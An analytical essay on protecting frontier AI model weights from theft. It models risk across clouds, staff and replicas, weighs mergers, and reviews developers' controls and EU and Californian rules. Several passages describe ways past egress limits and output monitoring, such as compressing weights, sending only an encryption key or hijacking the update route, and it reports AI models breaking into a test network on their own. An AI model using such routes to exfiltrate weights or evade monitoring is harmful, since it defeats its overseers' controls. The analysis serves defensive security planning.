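Checking an answer takes less computing time than writing it, because the model can process a finished answer in one pass instead of generating it token by token. The developer can also check a random sample instead of every message. If 1 per cent of messages carry stolen data, a sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one. But if the thief uses 1 per cent of the messages at one of ten equally busy sites, 0.1 per cent of the company's messages carry stolen data, and the sample has to be about 4,600. That is 460 per site,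 so the total amount of checking has to grow with the number of sites. A real system would need larger samples, because one odd message is weak evidence of theft.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights. For the largest, they calculated that a thief who avoided detection could use less than 0.5 per cent of the information in the answers. This would slow a theft at least 200-fold. Stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends about a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

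The paper's abstract gives a false alarm rate of 1 per cent for this result, but its list of contributions gives 0.01 per cent. Checking a billion honest tokens would produce 10 million false alarms at the first rate and 100,000 at the second. At either rate, the security team would have to look for patterns because it could not investigate each flagged token.

The calculation assumes that the weights cannot be compressed. Sixteenfold compression would cut the 200 days to about 12, largely offsetting the effect of output checking. Under the earlier formula, output checking would reduce the share s from 0.1 to roughly 0.005 and lengthen the 188-day theft of compressed weights to about ten years. The two papers measure this share differently, so the comparison is rough. The gap between 12 days and ten years comes mostly from how much traffic the thief controls, since the ten-year figure is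 based on only 200,000 accounts receiving text.

The 0.5 per cent is an upper limit for the answers tested, and the researchers expect real thieves to manage less. But the tests used ordinary chat questions, and a thief could look for ones that give the model more room to vary its answers. The researchers say nobody yet knows how much this would help. The main tests also left out a common way of speeding up models, in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check.

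The method also depends on several assumptions:

- The checking server is honest, even though the thief controls the servers that answer users.
- The records are complete, and nobody can alter them.
- The thief can't predict which answers the server will check, or choose the seeds.
- Data can leave only in answers to recorded questions, and not through the timing of messages or a forgotten connection.

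A developer with its own data centres could probably meet most of these conditions, but they are harder to meet across several partner clouds. On Amazon's Bedrock, for example, the developer cannot see customers' questions, so AWS would presumably have to keep the records and run the checks. The developer would then rely on AWS to detect theft from AWS's own machines.

### Thefts that bypass the limit

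None of these measures stops someone from carrying the weights out of the building. A 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, and a host's staff may be able to reach the machines. Greenblatt suggests searching everyone who leaves and making maintenance staff work in groups of five who watch each other. Greenblatt still thinks forcing thieves to enter the building would be a big improvement, since a foreign hacker can attack ten networks remotely but can't easily get someone into ten buildings.

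A thief may also need to send out very little data. Someone who has already copied an encrypted backup from a poorly guarded storage site needs only the key, which may be 32 bytes long. No usable limit on outgoing data would stop a key that small from being sent out. Small add-ons that customise a model for one client are hard to protect this way too. A thief could send out a 100-megabyte add-on in 2.4 hours from a service that sends a gigabyte a day, but would need the original model to use it.

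Intruders who control the servers can also use the model without moving it off them. They may be able to ask it for help with a cyberattack and send out only the answer, or collect its answers for distillation. Greenblatt considers unmonitored use considerably less bad than losing the weights, but thinks it could still cause huge problems.

The developer itself has to move complete copies of the weights past the limit. With 30 regions, each new version of a 2-terabyte model requires up to 60 terabytes of authorised transfers. Under the ordinary limit, a release could take months, so the developer needs a faster route for these transfers. A thief who takes over that route can send out a whole model at full speed, and the transfer may look like a routine update. A developer with more sites has to use the route more often and approve more destinations.

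A watermark like Miqu's could help a developer trace a stolen copy. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* describes one that records the data centre and the time. It survived a little further training, but the researchers did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. The developer would also need to obtain the stolen copy to read the watermark, which is unlikely if a state took the weights and kept them secret.

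## How the factors combine, and what the number of developers adds

A developer may keep its weights in three partner clouds, give 2,000 people some form of access and cap its outgoing data. Comparing it with one smaller developer, or with three, requires combining these factors into one figure, such as the chance that a thief gets the weights within a year.

Let p be the chance that a thief completes every step of a theft along one particular access path in a year. If the thief has a 10 per cent chance of reaching a usable copy and then a 20 per cent chance of getting the whole file out before anyone notices, p is 2 per cent (0.1 × 0.2). Two-party authorisation reduces p by lowering the 10 per cent, and an egress limit reduces it by lowering the 20 per cent.

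### Separate paths

Suppose a developer has two such paths, each with a 2 per cent chance, and success or failure on one has no bearing on the other. The chance that both hold for the year is 0.98 × 0.98, or 96.04 per cent, which leaves the thief a 3.96 per cent chance. Each further path multiplies the chance of a safe year by another 0.98. For n paths the rule is:

chance of theft = 1 − (1 − p)^n

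With p at 2 per cent, five paths give a 9.6 per cent chance of theft, 20 paths give 33 per cent and 100 paths give 87 per cent. When the total chance is small, it is close to n × p, so adding small risks together gives a good estimate.

The rule works reasonably well for data centres that unrelated companies run with different software, but it fails badly for replicas. By the earlier estimate, Project Rainier could hold at most about 7,800 replicas. If each had a 0.1 per cent chance of theft in a year, the formula would give the developer a 99.96 per cent risk, which would mean that nearly every large AI company lost its weights every year.

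The mistake is to treat each replica as a separate gamble, when one stolen login may open every replica in a trust domain.

### Adding a common cause

Safety engineers deal with the same difficulty in nuclear plants, where one flood or one badly written maintenance manual can disable several pumps. When several components fail from the same cause, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls it a common-cause failure. According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the first guidance on modelling such failures appeared in a 1975 American reactor safety study.

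The simplest method uses one extra number, β, for the share of each path's risk that comes from causes common to all the paths. The shared part of the risk is then βp, and it counts once, however many paths there are. The remaining part, (1 − β)p, belongs to each path separately and counts n times. The developer has a safe year only if the common cause doesn't occur and every path also survives its own separate risk:

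chance of theft = 1 − (1 − βp) × (1 − (1 − β)p)^n

The table keeps p at 2 per cent and compares 20 paths with 7,800.

| β (share of the risk that is common) | Chance of theft with 20 paths | Chance of theft with 7,800 paths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | Almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 19% | Almost 100% |
| 0.9 | 5.7% | Almost 100% |
| 0.99 | 2.4% | 79% |
| 0.9999 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% |

At β = 1, the number of paths makes no difference, because a single event compromises all of them or none. With 20 paths, a β of 0.9 removes most of the effect of having more paths. With thousands of replicas, even a tiny separate risk to each one matters, such as a server missing a security update or going for repair with the weights still on its disk. Extra replicas therefore add almost no risk only if the developer keeps them nearly identical.

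Nobody appears to have measured β for weight theft. Industrial safety engineers often estimate it by scoring a checklist about how components are designed and maintained. A developer could similarly score whether two sites use the same login system, software version, monitoring and repair contractor. The estimate would rest on judgement, but it would be better than assuming that β is 0 or 1.

#### Why sharing helps in one place and hurts in another

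Rausand and Lundteigen warn that common causes can defeat redundancy. If a reactor needs only one of two pumps and each has a 2 per cent chance of failing, the chance of losing both is 0.04 per cent when the failures are independent. At β = 0.9, it is about 1.8 per cent, or 45 times as high. In the table above, by contrast, a higher β lowers the chance of theft, because one failed path is enough for a theft, whereas both pumps must fail to endanger the reactor.

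A thief has to defeat every protection along a path. If a path has three protections that each have a 10 per cent chance of failing, and they fail independently, the thief has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting past all three (0.1³). If half of each protection's risk comes from a common cause, such as one administrator who can switch off all three, the chance rises to about 5 per cent.

A developer would therefore like its protections to have as little in common as possible. Sharing controls between sites involves a tradeoff. If a company replaces ten login systems with one that is just as hard to break into, it reduces the chance of a breach, but a breach now exposes all ten sites. If the shared system is easier to break into because it needs more exceptions and administrators, p rises, which may cancel this benefit.

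### One developer against three

The next comparison uses invented yearly figures, chosen only to show how the arithmetic works:

- A developer's central systems, such as its login system and the software that distributes new models, have a 1 per cent chance of leading to a theft.
- Each partner cloud adds 2 per cent.
- Each person with access adds 1 in 100,000, whether that person steals the weights or somebody else steals the person's login.

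A large developer uses three clouds and gives 2,000 people access. Its chance of a safe year is 0.99 × 0.98³ × 0.99999^2000, or 91.3 per cent, which leaves a risk of 8.7 per cent. A small developer with one cloud and 300 people has a risk of 3.3 per cent. Three small developers may each use a separate cloud or all share one.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one model is stolen | Average number of models stolen per year |
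|---|---|---|
| One large developer: three clouds, 2,000 people | 8.7% | 0.087 |
| One small developer: one cloud, 300 people | 3.3% | 0.033 |
| Three small developers with separate clouds | 9.5% | 0.098 |
| Three small developers sharing a cloud, where one breach exposes all | 5.8% | 0.098 |

The large developer is only slightly less exposed than the three small ones put together, because it uses as many clouds as they do combined and gives access to more than twice as many people. Counting only developers would put its risk at a third of theirs.

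The last two rows have the same average because each small developer faces a 3.3 per cent risk in both cases. When the developers share a cloud, thefts happen less often but tend to take more models at once. The chance of losing all three models in the same year rises from roughly 1 in 29,000 to just over 2 per cent. A shared cloud is therefore preferable if the main worry is any frontier model reaching a thief, while separate clouds are preferable if the main worry is one thief getting all three.

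For small chances like these, the risk in percentage points is close to a plain sum:

risk ≈ 1 × (central systems) + 2 × (clouds) + 0.001 × (people)

That gives 9 for the large developer (1 + 6 + 2) and 9.9 for the three small ones with separate clouds (3 + 6 + 0.9). The number of developers affects the sum only indirectly, because each developer brings its own central systems and usually its own clouds and staff.

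#### Changing the inputs

All the inputs are guesses, so the useful results are those that hold when the guesses change. Each row below changes one input and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Large developer | Any of three small developers, separate clouds | One small developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Central systems at 0.1% | 7.8% | 7.0% | 2.4% |
| Central systems at 5% | 12.4% | 20.0% | 7.2% |
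| Each cloud at 0.5% | 4.4% | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| Each cloud at 5% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 6.2% |
| Each person at 1 in 10,000 | 23.7% | 16.5% | 5.8% |
| Each person at 1 in a million | 7.0% | 8.8% | 3.0% |

The ranking of the large developer against the three small ones depends on the assumptions. It reverses if central systems are very secure or if individual people are a bigger danger than assumed. With the original rates, it would also reverse if the large developer gave access to more than about 2,900 people. The public data isn't good enough to show which row is nearest the truth.

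The small developer has the lowest risk in every row because it has less of everything. With the original figures, moving the large developer from three clouds to one would cut its risk from 8.7 to 4.9 per cent, a much bigger change than the 0.8-point gap between one large developer and three small ones. The reduction would shrink to about one point if each cloud carried only a 0.5 per cent risk, so the case for using fewer clouds depends on how secure they are.

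### What the thief is looking for

The formulas so far fit *opportunistic* attackers, who try whatever they come across and take any model they can get. Each exposed server or leaked password gives them another chance, so the risk grows with the number of paths. A *targeted* attacker studies the possible paths and picks the easiest. If that attacker makes one attempt and judges the paths correctly, the chance of theft is the highest p of any path.

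When a developer closes, the effect on theft risk depends far more on which developer it is than on the drop in the number of developers. Suppose four developers each have a 1 per cent risk and a fifth has a 10 per cent risk. Opportunists who try all five have a 13.5 per cent chance of getting at least one model, while a targeted attacker has a 10 per cent chance. If one of the four secure developers closes, the opportunists' chance falls to 12.7 per cent and the targeted attacker's does not change. If the weak developer closes instead, the opportunists' chance falls to 3.9 per cent and the targeted attacker's to 1 per cent.

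Few attackers fit either description exactly. An attacker who misjudges the easiest route may have to try several, and a state agency with the resources to attack every developer will do so. The adding-up formula then applies again. An attacker who wants one particular company's model will ignore the other developers but still look for the easiest path through that company's clouds and staff.

Research on ordinary internet crime helps explain why frontier developers can't rely on being one target among many. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that most internet users escape harm, even though many take poor precautions, because a criminal who attacks people en masse has to make money on average. Learning the name of someone's dog might open one bank account, but learning a million dogs' names would cost more than it brought in. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*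 adds that attacks requiring effort for each victim make sense only when the value is visible and highly concentrated.

The few frontier developers meet both conditions. Their names are public and a single file of model weights may be worth billions of dollars, so an attacker can justify spending months on one of them. An extra developer may draw some attackers away from the others, but only if those attackers are short of time or money. A merger that produces one clearly superior model concentrates the value further.

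### What a merger would change

Suppose the three small developers with separate clouds merge, keep one model and continue serving the same customers. The number of replicas hardly changes, and the merged company can leave a cloud only if it finds enough chips elsewhere. It replaces three sets of central systems with one and starts with 900 people who have access. The table uses the same invented rates as before, except where noted.

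| After the merger | Chance of theft per year |
|---|---|
| No merger, for comparison | 9.5% |
| Three clouds, 900 people | 7.7% |
| One cloud, 900 people | 3.8% |
| Three clouds, staff with access grow to 2,000 | 8.7% |
| Three clouds, 900 people, every individual risk a quarter higher | 9.5% |
| Three clouds, 900 people, every individual risk halved | 3.9% |

The merger lowers the risk by less than two points. Either moving to one cloud afterwards or halving every risk through better security would lower it by nearly four more points, about twice as much. If the merged company attracted slightly better attackers and each risk rose by a quarter, the merger's benefit would disappear.

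The remaining model is also more likely to be stolen than any of the three was before, with an annual chance of 7.7 per cent compared with 3.3 per cent. That may be acceptable if the other two models no longer exist. But if the pooled chips and researchers produce a better model, each theft does more damage. The merger reduces the average number of models stolen from 0.098 a year to 0.077, so expected harm rises if losing the new model would be more than about 1.3 times as bad as losing one of the old ones. The threshold is slightly lower if stealing a second similar model would have added little harm.

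Forethought uses "centralising" both for merging AGI projects and for shutting down all but the leader, and the two can have different effects on security. If two of the small developers closed and the third served all their customers with its existing cloud and 300 people, the risk would fall to 3.3 per cent. If it had to take over the other two clouds to get enough chips, the risk would be 7.1 per cent.

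#### The case for merging

The best argument for merging is that some security costs are the same for a company of any size. Whether 300 people have access or 900, a developer needs specialists on duty at night, a team that tests its defences and possibly custom hardware. Suppose a programme that could resist a leading state costs $300 million a year, and each of three developers has $200 million to spend on security. None can afford the programme alone, but after a merger they could pay for it with half their combined budget. These figures are invented too, but if security has a threshold like this, the merger could reduce every individual risk at once, which produced the large fall in the table.

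The merged company can also shut down duplicate systems. One reader who replied to Forethought's essay online argued that for a fixed total of resources, a single project has less to defend. An author replied that if three labs have 100 employees each and the government then puts much more money into a single project with 1,000, 700 more people could leak something.

The reader and the author can both be right, because they agree on how to count the risk and disagree only about what would happen. At the invented rates above, 700 extra people add 0.7 percentage points of risk, while retiring two sets of central systems removes 2. The extra people would outweigh that reduction only if each carried a risk above about 1 in 35,000. An ordinary commercial merger would probably be closer to the reader's version, and a national crash programme closer to the author's.

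A merger can also remove a weak developer. Another reader wrote that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them, which describes well what a targeted attacker faces. But the merger helps only once the weaker company's machines meet the stronger company's standards. Until then, it may increase the risk of theft, because engineers often connect the two networks early, and an attacker might then use a login stolen at the weaker company to reach the stronger one's weights.

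#### Replies about independence and good-enough security

A commenter replying to Forethought applied the formula for separate paths to admittedly made-up numbers. In this example, an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of success against a single project. Against three projects, the attacker's effort is divided and the chance against each falls to 33 per cent, so the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.67³, or 70 per cent. For the three projects to be as safe as the single one, the chance against each would have to fall to about 21 per cent.

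This argument is reasonable if the projects have different security, as the commenter assumed. But frontier developers use some of the same clouds, chips and software. If half of each project's risk came from common causes, the chance of at least one theft would be 51 per cent, almost the same as for the single project. The argument for merging projects just to reduce their number is weakest where the developers already have a lot in common.

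One of the essay's authors replied differently, arguing that several projects don't need to be as secure as one, as long as each is secure enough. The author expected that the US government could bring two to five projects up to RAND's SL4, and perhaps SL5. If so, the projects could get most of the benefit of shared costs without merging. Securing them to that level would probably require a lot of money and government staff, and the essay says that its authors are not experts on whether the government could do it.

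*AI Security Priorities* gives this alternative some support. It says that AI companies face threats from states that none of them can deal with alone, and proposes that governments share classified intelligence about attackers and help pay for protections that the companies can't justify commercially. The experts it consulted ranked sharing information about threats and incidents second among the most important priorities, and such partnerships sixth. Irregular, which helped write the agenda, could gain business from these partnerships. Joint funding would spread the fixed costs, but each developer would keep its own central systems, and each weak developer would remain a target until it improved.

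#### Bigger teams

The formula adds a small risk for every extra person but leaves out the ways colleagues can stop each other. In a similar debate about nuclear security, Scott Sagan warned that adding guards could make a site less secure, partly because any new guard might be working with the attackers. In his reply, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) accepts that risk but points out that a small force may not have enough people for a two-person rule, while a larger one does.

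The same could be true of a developer with only a few administrators, who may have to work alone at night. A merged company could put two on every shift. But Bunn's other argument for numbers does not apply to weight theft. One traitor among 20 guards makes little difference in a fight against three intruders, but one traitor with a usable copy of the weights can be enough for a theft, however many honest colleagues there are.

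Bunn also cites some evidence, mostly from interviews, that American nuclear plants overworked their guards and rushed their hiring and background checks when they had to strengthen security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A merger that trims three experienced teams would avoid this problem, but a government project that hired 700 people in a hurry would quite likely have it. The risk per person might then rise along with the number of people.

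### When each attempt gets cheaper

Attackers have limited money, so they may not try every path. Suppose a developer has 100 separate paths and each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success. A criminal group with $1 million, the rough limit for RAND's OC3 class, can afford ten attempts if each costs $100,000. Its chance of success is 9.6 per cent, and ten more paths would not change that. If each attempt costs $1,000, the group can try all 100 paths and has a 63 per cent chance. Ten more paths would raise that to 67 per cent. An extra path therefore adds more risk when attempts are cheap, because somebody will probably try it.

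AI is greatly reducing the effort that some attempts take. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. The network, called Zero Energy, had stronger protections than an earlier test network and no deliberately planted weaknesses. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

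GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. At $168 a run, the $10,000 that RAND allows for an operation by a capable individual would pay for about 60 attempts, and a criminal group's $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000.

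In April, the AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete a much easier 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, and that no earlier model had completed it. A developer that decided in the spring that an obscure path would take criminals too much effort would have to reconsider by December.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the test differed from a real theft in ways the institute set out. Nobody was monitoring the network or responding, so the result can't show whether the models would have escaped notice. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems, which is where most copies of frontier weights are. A setup error also gave the models more internal access at the start than the institute had intended, though no login credentials. The models did not have to move terabytes of weights past an egress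 limit. The $168 covers only the use of the model, and a real thief would have other costs.

The setup error makes the result a poor guide to breaking in from outside, but a fairly good one to what a thief could do after getting a foothold through a careless contractor or a badly secured supplier. The AI Security Institute had also switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public versions, and most criminals would not have a model without them. But someone who had stolen the weights could remove the safeguards, so one successful theft could make the next one easier.

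Results on real products are less dramatic. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which models looked for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17 per cent, but neither solved any in the top "Elite" category. Breaking into the most secure paths may therefore still require expert attackers, while breaking into moderately secure ones requires them less and less.

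Cheap discovery of flaws also affects β. If a model finds a new flaw in software that ten sites use, the thief can reuse the attack at all ten at little extra cost. Using different software at each site would prevent this reuse. But the thief could afford to look for a separate flaw in each program, and the developer would have ten programs to keep secure.

Defenders can use the same models to search their own networks first. One search might cost a few hundred dollars, but repairing what it finds takes longer than the search itself. The developer has to repair every distinct path, because a thief needs only one that is still open. In a partner cloud, the developer would probably also need the host's permission to search, and the host would have to make many of the repairs.

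## Limiting copies and access: current practice, rules and costs

A developer can try to reduce the number of access paths as well as repair them one at a time. In a 2024 study, RAND advised developers to move all copies of their weights onto a limited number of systems with access controls and monitoring. In a newsletter about the study, RAND said developers could immediately reduce the number of people authorised to access the weights, set up programmes against insider theft, and hire outsiders to attack their defences as a real thief would.

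### How far developers have followed RAND

Developers seem to have done more to limit people's access to weights than to limit the number of copies. Anthropic cut the number of accounts with standing access in spring 2026, though it gave no figures. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have added outside hosts, which has increased the number of places that may hold weights.

"A limited number of systems" is open to interpretation. A developer that runs thousands of replicas under a single set of controls could reasonably claim to follow the advice, but that claim is harder to make for six environments run by several companies.

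There is little public evidence from outside tests of AI developers' security. According to ai.rud.is, a staff member of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the software Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has patched. No leading developer appears to have published results from a similar attempt to steal its weights.

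### Anthropic's ten controls

The most detailed public list of protections comes from Anthropic, which described ten "notable" controls in February 2026 and listed the same ten in August. The middle column below is an interpretation of which part of the risk each control mainly affects.

| Control | Mainly affects | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Egress limits | Outgoing data | Slow down the copying of very large files and make it easier to detect |
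| Approval by a second employee | People | Stops one person from getting access alone |
| Cloud storage restrictions | Copies | Block anyone from writing weights to storage outside Anthropic's perimeter |
| Approved software only | Paths | Blocks malware on employees' devices |
| Physical security keys | Paths | Defeat fake login pages |
| Approved devices only | Paths | Stops logins from a thief's own computer |
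| Hourly re-authentication | Paths | Shortens the useful life of a stolen login |
| Network segmentation | Paths | Makes it harder to move from a less sensitive system to a more sensitive one |
| Rules on network location | Paths | Reject commands from outside approved networks |
| Central monitoring | Detection on any path | Collects logs in one place and flags unusual activity |

Six of the ten make particular access paths harder to use, but none caps the number of copies, sites or people. The storage restrictions come closest, because they should prevent an engineer from leaving a checkpoint in an unapproved account. They don't limit the number of copies within the approved perimeter, though, and that perimeter presumably expands whenever Anthropic starts using a new host.

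In the earlier formula, these controls mostly reduce p, the thief's chance of success on each path, and do much less to reduce n, the number of paths. That is a sensible choice for a company that keeps needing more chips, but as n grows, p has to keep falling to hold the risk steady. If a developer goes from three clouds to six, the risk from each has to halve to keep the total cloud risk about the same.

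Anthropic says it plans for six categories of attack, including physical attacks and attacks through suppliers. None of the ten controls it lists is a physical measure such as a guard or a camera. Anthropic may have unlisted physical measures, but in rented data centres they would mostly belong to the host.

### What OpenAI and Google have published

The most detailed account from OpenAI appears to be a June 2024 post about its research systems. OpenAI said it required several people to approve access, kept weights in storage that staff could reach only over private connections, and allowed outgoing traffic only to approved internet addresses. The address restriction stops a thief from sending weights to an unknown server, but not to an approved one where the thief has an account, such as a common file-sharing service. Anthropic's limit on the rate of outgoing data slows both kinds of transfer.

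The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened these rules further after concerns about foreign spying. OpenAI had put some of its technology on computers with no internet connection and installed fingerprint scanners at some doors.

In a 2023 statement in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said it shared weights only with Microsoft and described access through a query interface as a way to control both weights and source code. That reasoning still holds for ordinary customers, but it does not cover the hosts OpenAI has added since.

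Google has published more about its security targets than about its controls. The 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends a RAND security level for each dangerous capability a model might reach. It suggests roughly SL2 for a model that could significantly help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. The framework does not include the number of people who can read Gemini's weights or the number of sites that store them.

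The three companies publish such different information that an outsider can't use it to rank them. Anthropic publishes the most about its limits, so it is also the easiest to criticise.

### The December 2026 ratings

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (summarised in Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). SL3 is supposed to stop criminal groups and ordinary insiders, so a company slightly below it may not reliably stop even these attackers.

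Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the US National Security Council and has looked into both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither fully met SL3. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do much more and that the government should require it. RAND thanked both Neuberger and Anthropic's Jason Clinton for contributing to its 2024 study, so people on both sides of this dispute helped with the research behind the scale.

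Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. The objection has some merit. Anthropic keeps important details of its controls secret, and an assessor who has to guess at them could rate the company too low, or too high if they assume that a control works as described. Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by giving RAND or another assessor access.

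The disagreement is also fairly narrow. In its August report, Anthropic said that neither it nor any other frontier developer could stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers who use new chains of unknown flaws. Anthropic is well placed to judge its own defences but has less basis for judging Google's, because Google runs its own data centres and doesn't open them to competitors. The reported reviews did not cover Google either.

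Each company also gets a single rating, and it is unclear from the published account whether that rating describes the company's main systems or its least secure host.

### European and Californian rules

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for each model and its physical infrastructure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, while Meta refused.

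The code is unusually specific about copies, recommending a secure internal registry of every device and location where a developer stores a model's weights. It also recommends encrypting stored weights, alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, and a review at least every six months of who and what has access. A developer can use other measures if they achieve the same aims.

A registry would help developers find forgotten checkpoints and uncleared caches, though it would not reduce the number of copies. Keeping it complete is hard when another company runs the machines. On Bedrock, for example, the developer would have to rely on AWS to report where the files are. Because the wording refers to *stored* weights, it may not cover the thousands of replicas in chip memory. The registry would also be very useful to a thief, since it lists where the copies are.

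The code's security duties don't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anybody can download. This probably exempts most of the old Claude models that Anthropic has promised to preserve. For other models, the duties last until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

Each signatory must also name the kinds of attacker its security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders. Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders is hard to reconcile with this, although the code does not require security that stops every insider. METR (2025) has published an example of such a policy for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the code's safety and security chapter.

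California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law does not require any particular protection, so a company could keep its weights at 50 sites and still comply if it published its approach and followed it.

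SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Weight theft counts only if it causes death or injury, so a developer might never have to report that a government agency had copied a frontier model and used it for espionage. The European code is stricter here, asking signatories to report serious security breaches, including weight theft, within five days. These reports go to regulators, not the public, so they would not necessarily improve the public record of thefts.

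Both sets of rules mainly require developers to know and explain what they have. Neither limits the number of copies, sites or people with access. RAND recommended more than this, but a regulator would need the information these rules require before it could enforce a limit.

### Confining weights by treaty

An international agreement could go further and allow frontier weights only at a few sites that inspectors can check. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft agreement in November 2025 that comes close to this. Under the draft, the United States, China and other members would move any cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared, monitored facilities.

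The draft agreement aims to prevent dangerous training, not theft, but it would also keep most running copies of large models in known places. Inspectors can count chips much more easily than weight files, because a large cluster uses a lot of electricity and its chip purchases leave sales records, while a stolen file fits on a pocket drive. An agreement could therefore make a stolen copy harder to use, but inspectors could never prove that no hidden copy existed.

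Even the limit on use has a gap, because a thief could compress the model and run it on a cluster below the threshold. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them hold 1.28 terabytes, too little for a 2-terabyte model. But a version compressed to half a terabyte fits on seven chips (7 × 80 = 560 gigabytes). The cluster could serve only a small number of users at a time, which would be no use for a commercial service but might be enough for a small team of hackers.

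Inspections also put a new group of people near the weights. If China and the United States inspected each other's sites, each would admit inspectors from the country most likely to want its models. Inspectors could work with sealed instruments and stay away from the servers, but the host country would have to trust the instruments.

### What the limits cost

Restricting access slows researchers down. Suppose a researcher who studies a model's internal workings starts ten experiments a day, and a colleague takes 20 minutes to approve each one. The researcher could spend up to 200 minutes a day waiting. If the colleague instead approves the researcher's program once each morning, the wait falls to 20 minutes, but the program can then access the weights all day.

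Limits on access to weights slow down safety researchers, among others, because looking for hidden goals or deception inside a model often requires its weights. Most other staff would lose very little time, because they need only the model's answers.

Security also takes staff away from other work. In 2024 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy estimated that the ASL-3 security standard would occupy roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the company's employees. A standard that could stop an attack by a leading state would take more staff, though no developer has published an estimate.

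Running a model at fewer sites can reduce the number of requests it can handle, by an amount that depends on where the chips are. Suppose a developer runs its best model on 100,000 chips, spread evenly across ten sites. If it confines the model to two sites, 20,000 chips remain, and the model can handle about a fifth as many requests. The developer can recover some of the loss by moving smaller models and other work out of those two sites, but its options are limited because the sites may have different kinds of chips and software, and all of them may already be full.

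Fewer sites also make the service less resilient. If a developer wants to keep serving everybody after losing any one of n equal sites, the other n − 1 have to carry the full load. Total capacity then has to be n ÷ (n − 1) times what customers use:

| Number of sites | Capacity needed to survive the loss of one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 200% |
| 3 | 150% |
| 5 | 125% |
| 10 | 111% |

Going from ten sites to two would therefore take about 80 per cent more chips for the same protection against an outage. In October 2025, for example, a fault in Amazon's Northern Virginia region disrupted many online services for much of a day. Rather than add chips, a developer could accept longer outages for its best model and let customers fall back on a weaker one.

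Distance is a smaller problem. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal takes at least 80 milliseconds to travel 8,000 kilometres and back. A user waiting several seconds for a written answer would hardly notice this delay, though it matters more in a spoken conversation.

The customers most likely to leave are those who need their data to stay in a particular country, such as banks and governments. A developer with sites in only two countries might be unable to serve them. Other customers could still use the model from anywhere, because limiting where the weights are stored does not limit who can send questions to the model.

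Debates about restricting AI often confuse limits on who may use a model with limits on how many sites hold its weights. In a plan for cybersecurity, OpenAI argues against giving frontier hacking abilities to only a few selected organisations and says a wide range of defenders should have them, including banks and infrastructure operators. This is a good argument against restricting who may use a model, but a much weaker one against keeping the weights at two well-guarded sites, as long as those sites have enough chips to serve all the defenders.

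### Keeping only the strongest models in few places

A developer could avoid most of these costs by applying the limits only to its strongest model. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which also puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3, proposes starting with the models that companies use internally.

In February 2026, none of Anthropic's internal-only models was more capable than Opus 4.6, which was already on four commercial services, so its most valuable weights were also widely copied. By August, its best model was Model 2, which it kept for internal use. Axios reports that staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, agent work and producing training data.

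Heavy use inside one company needs fairly few chips. Suppose 5,000 employees each keep four AI agents running, and one replica can serve 200 agents at once. The company needs 100 replicas, or 6,400 chips at 64 per replica, which could all be in one data centre. With one host and 300 people who can access the weights, the invented rates used earlier would give a yearly theft risk of 3.3 per cent, compared with 8.7 per cent for a developer with three clouds and 2,000 such people. This assumes that the systems that distribute the company's public models don't also expose the internal one.

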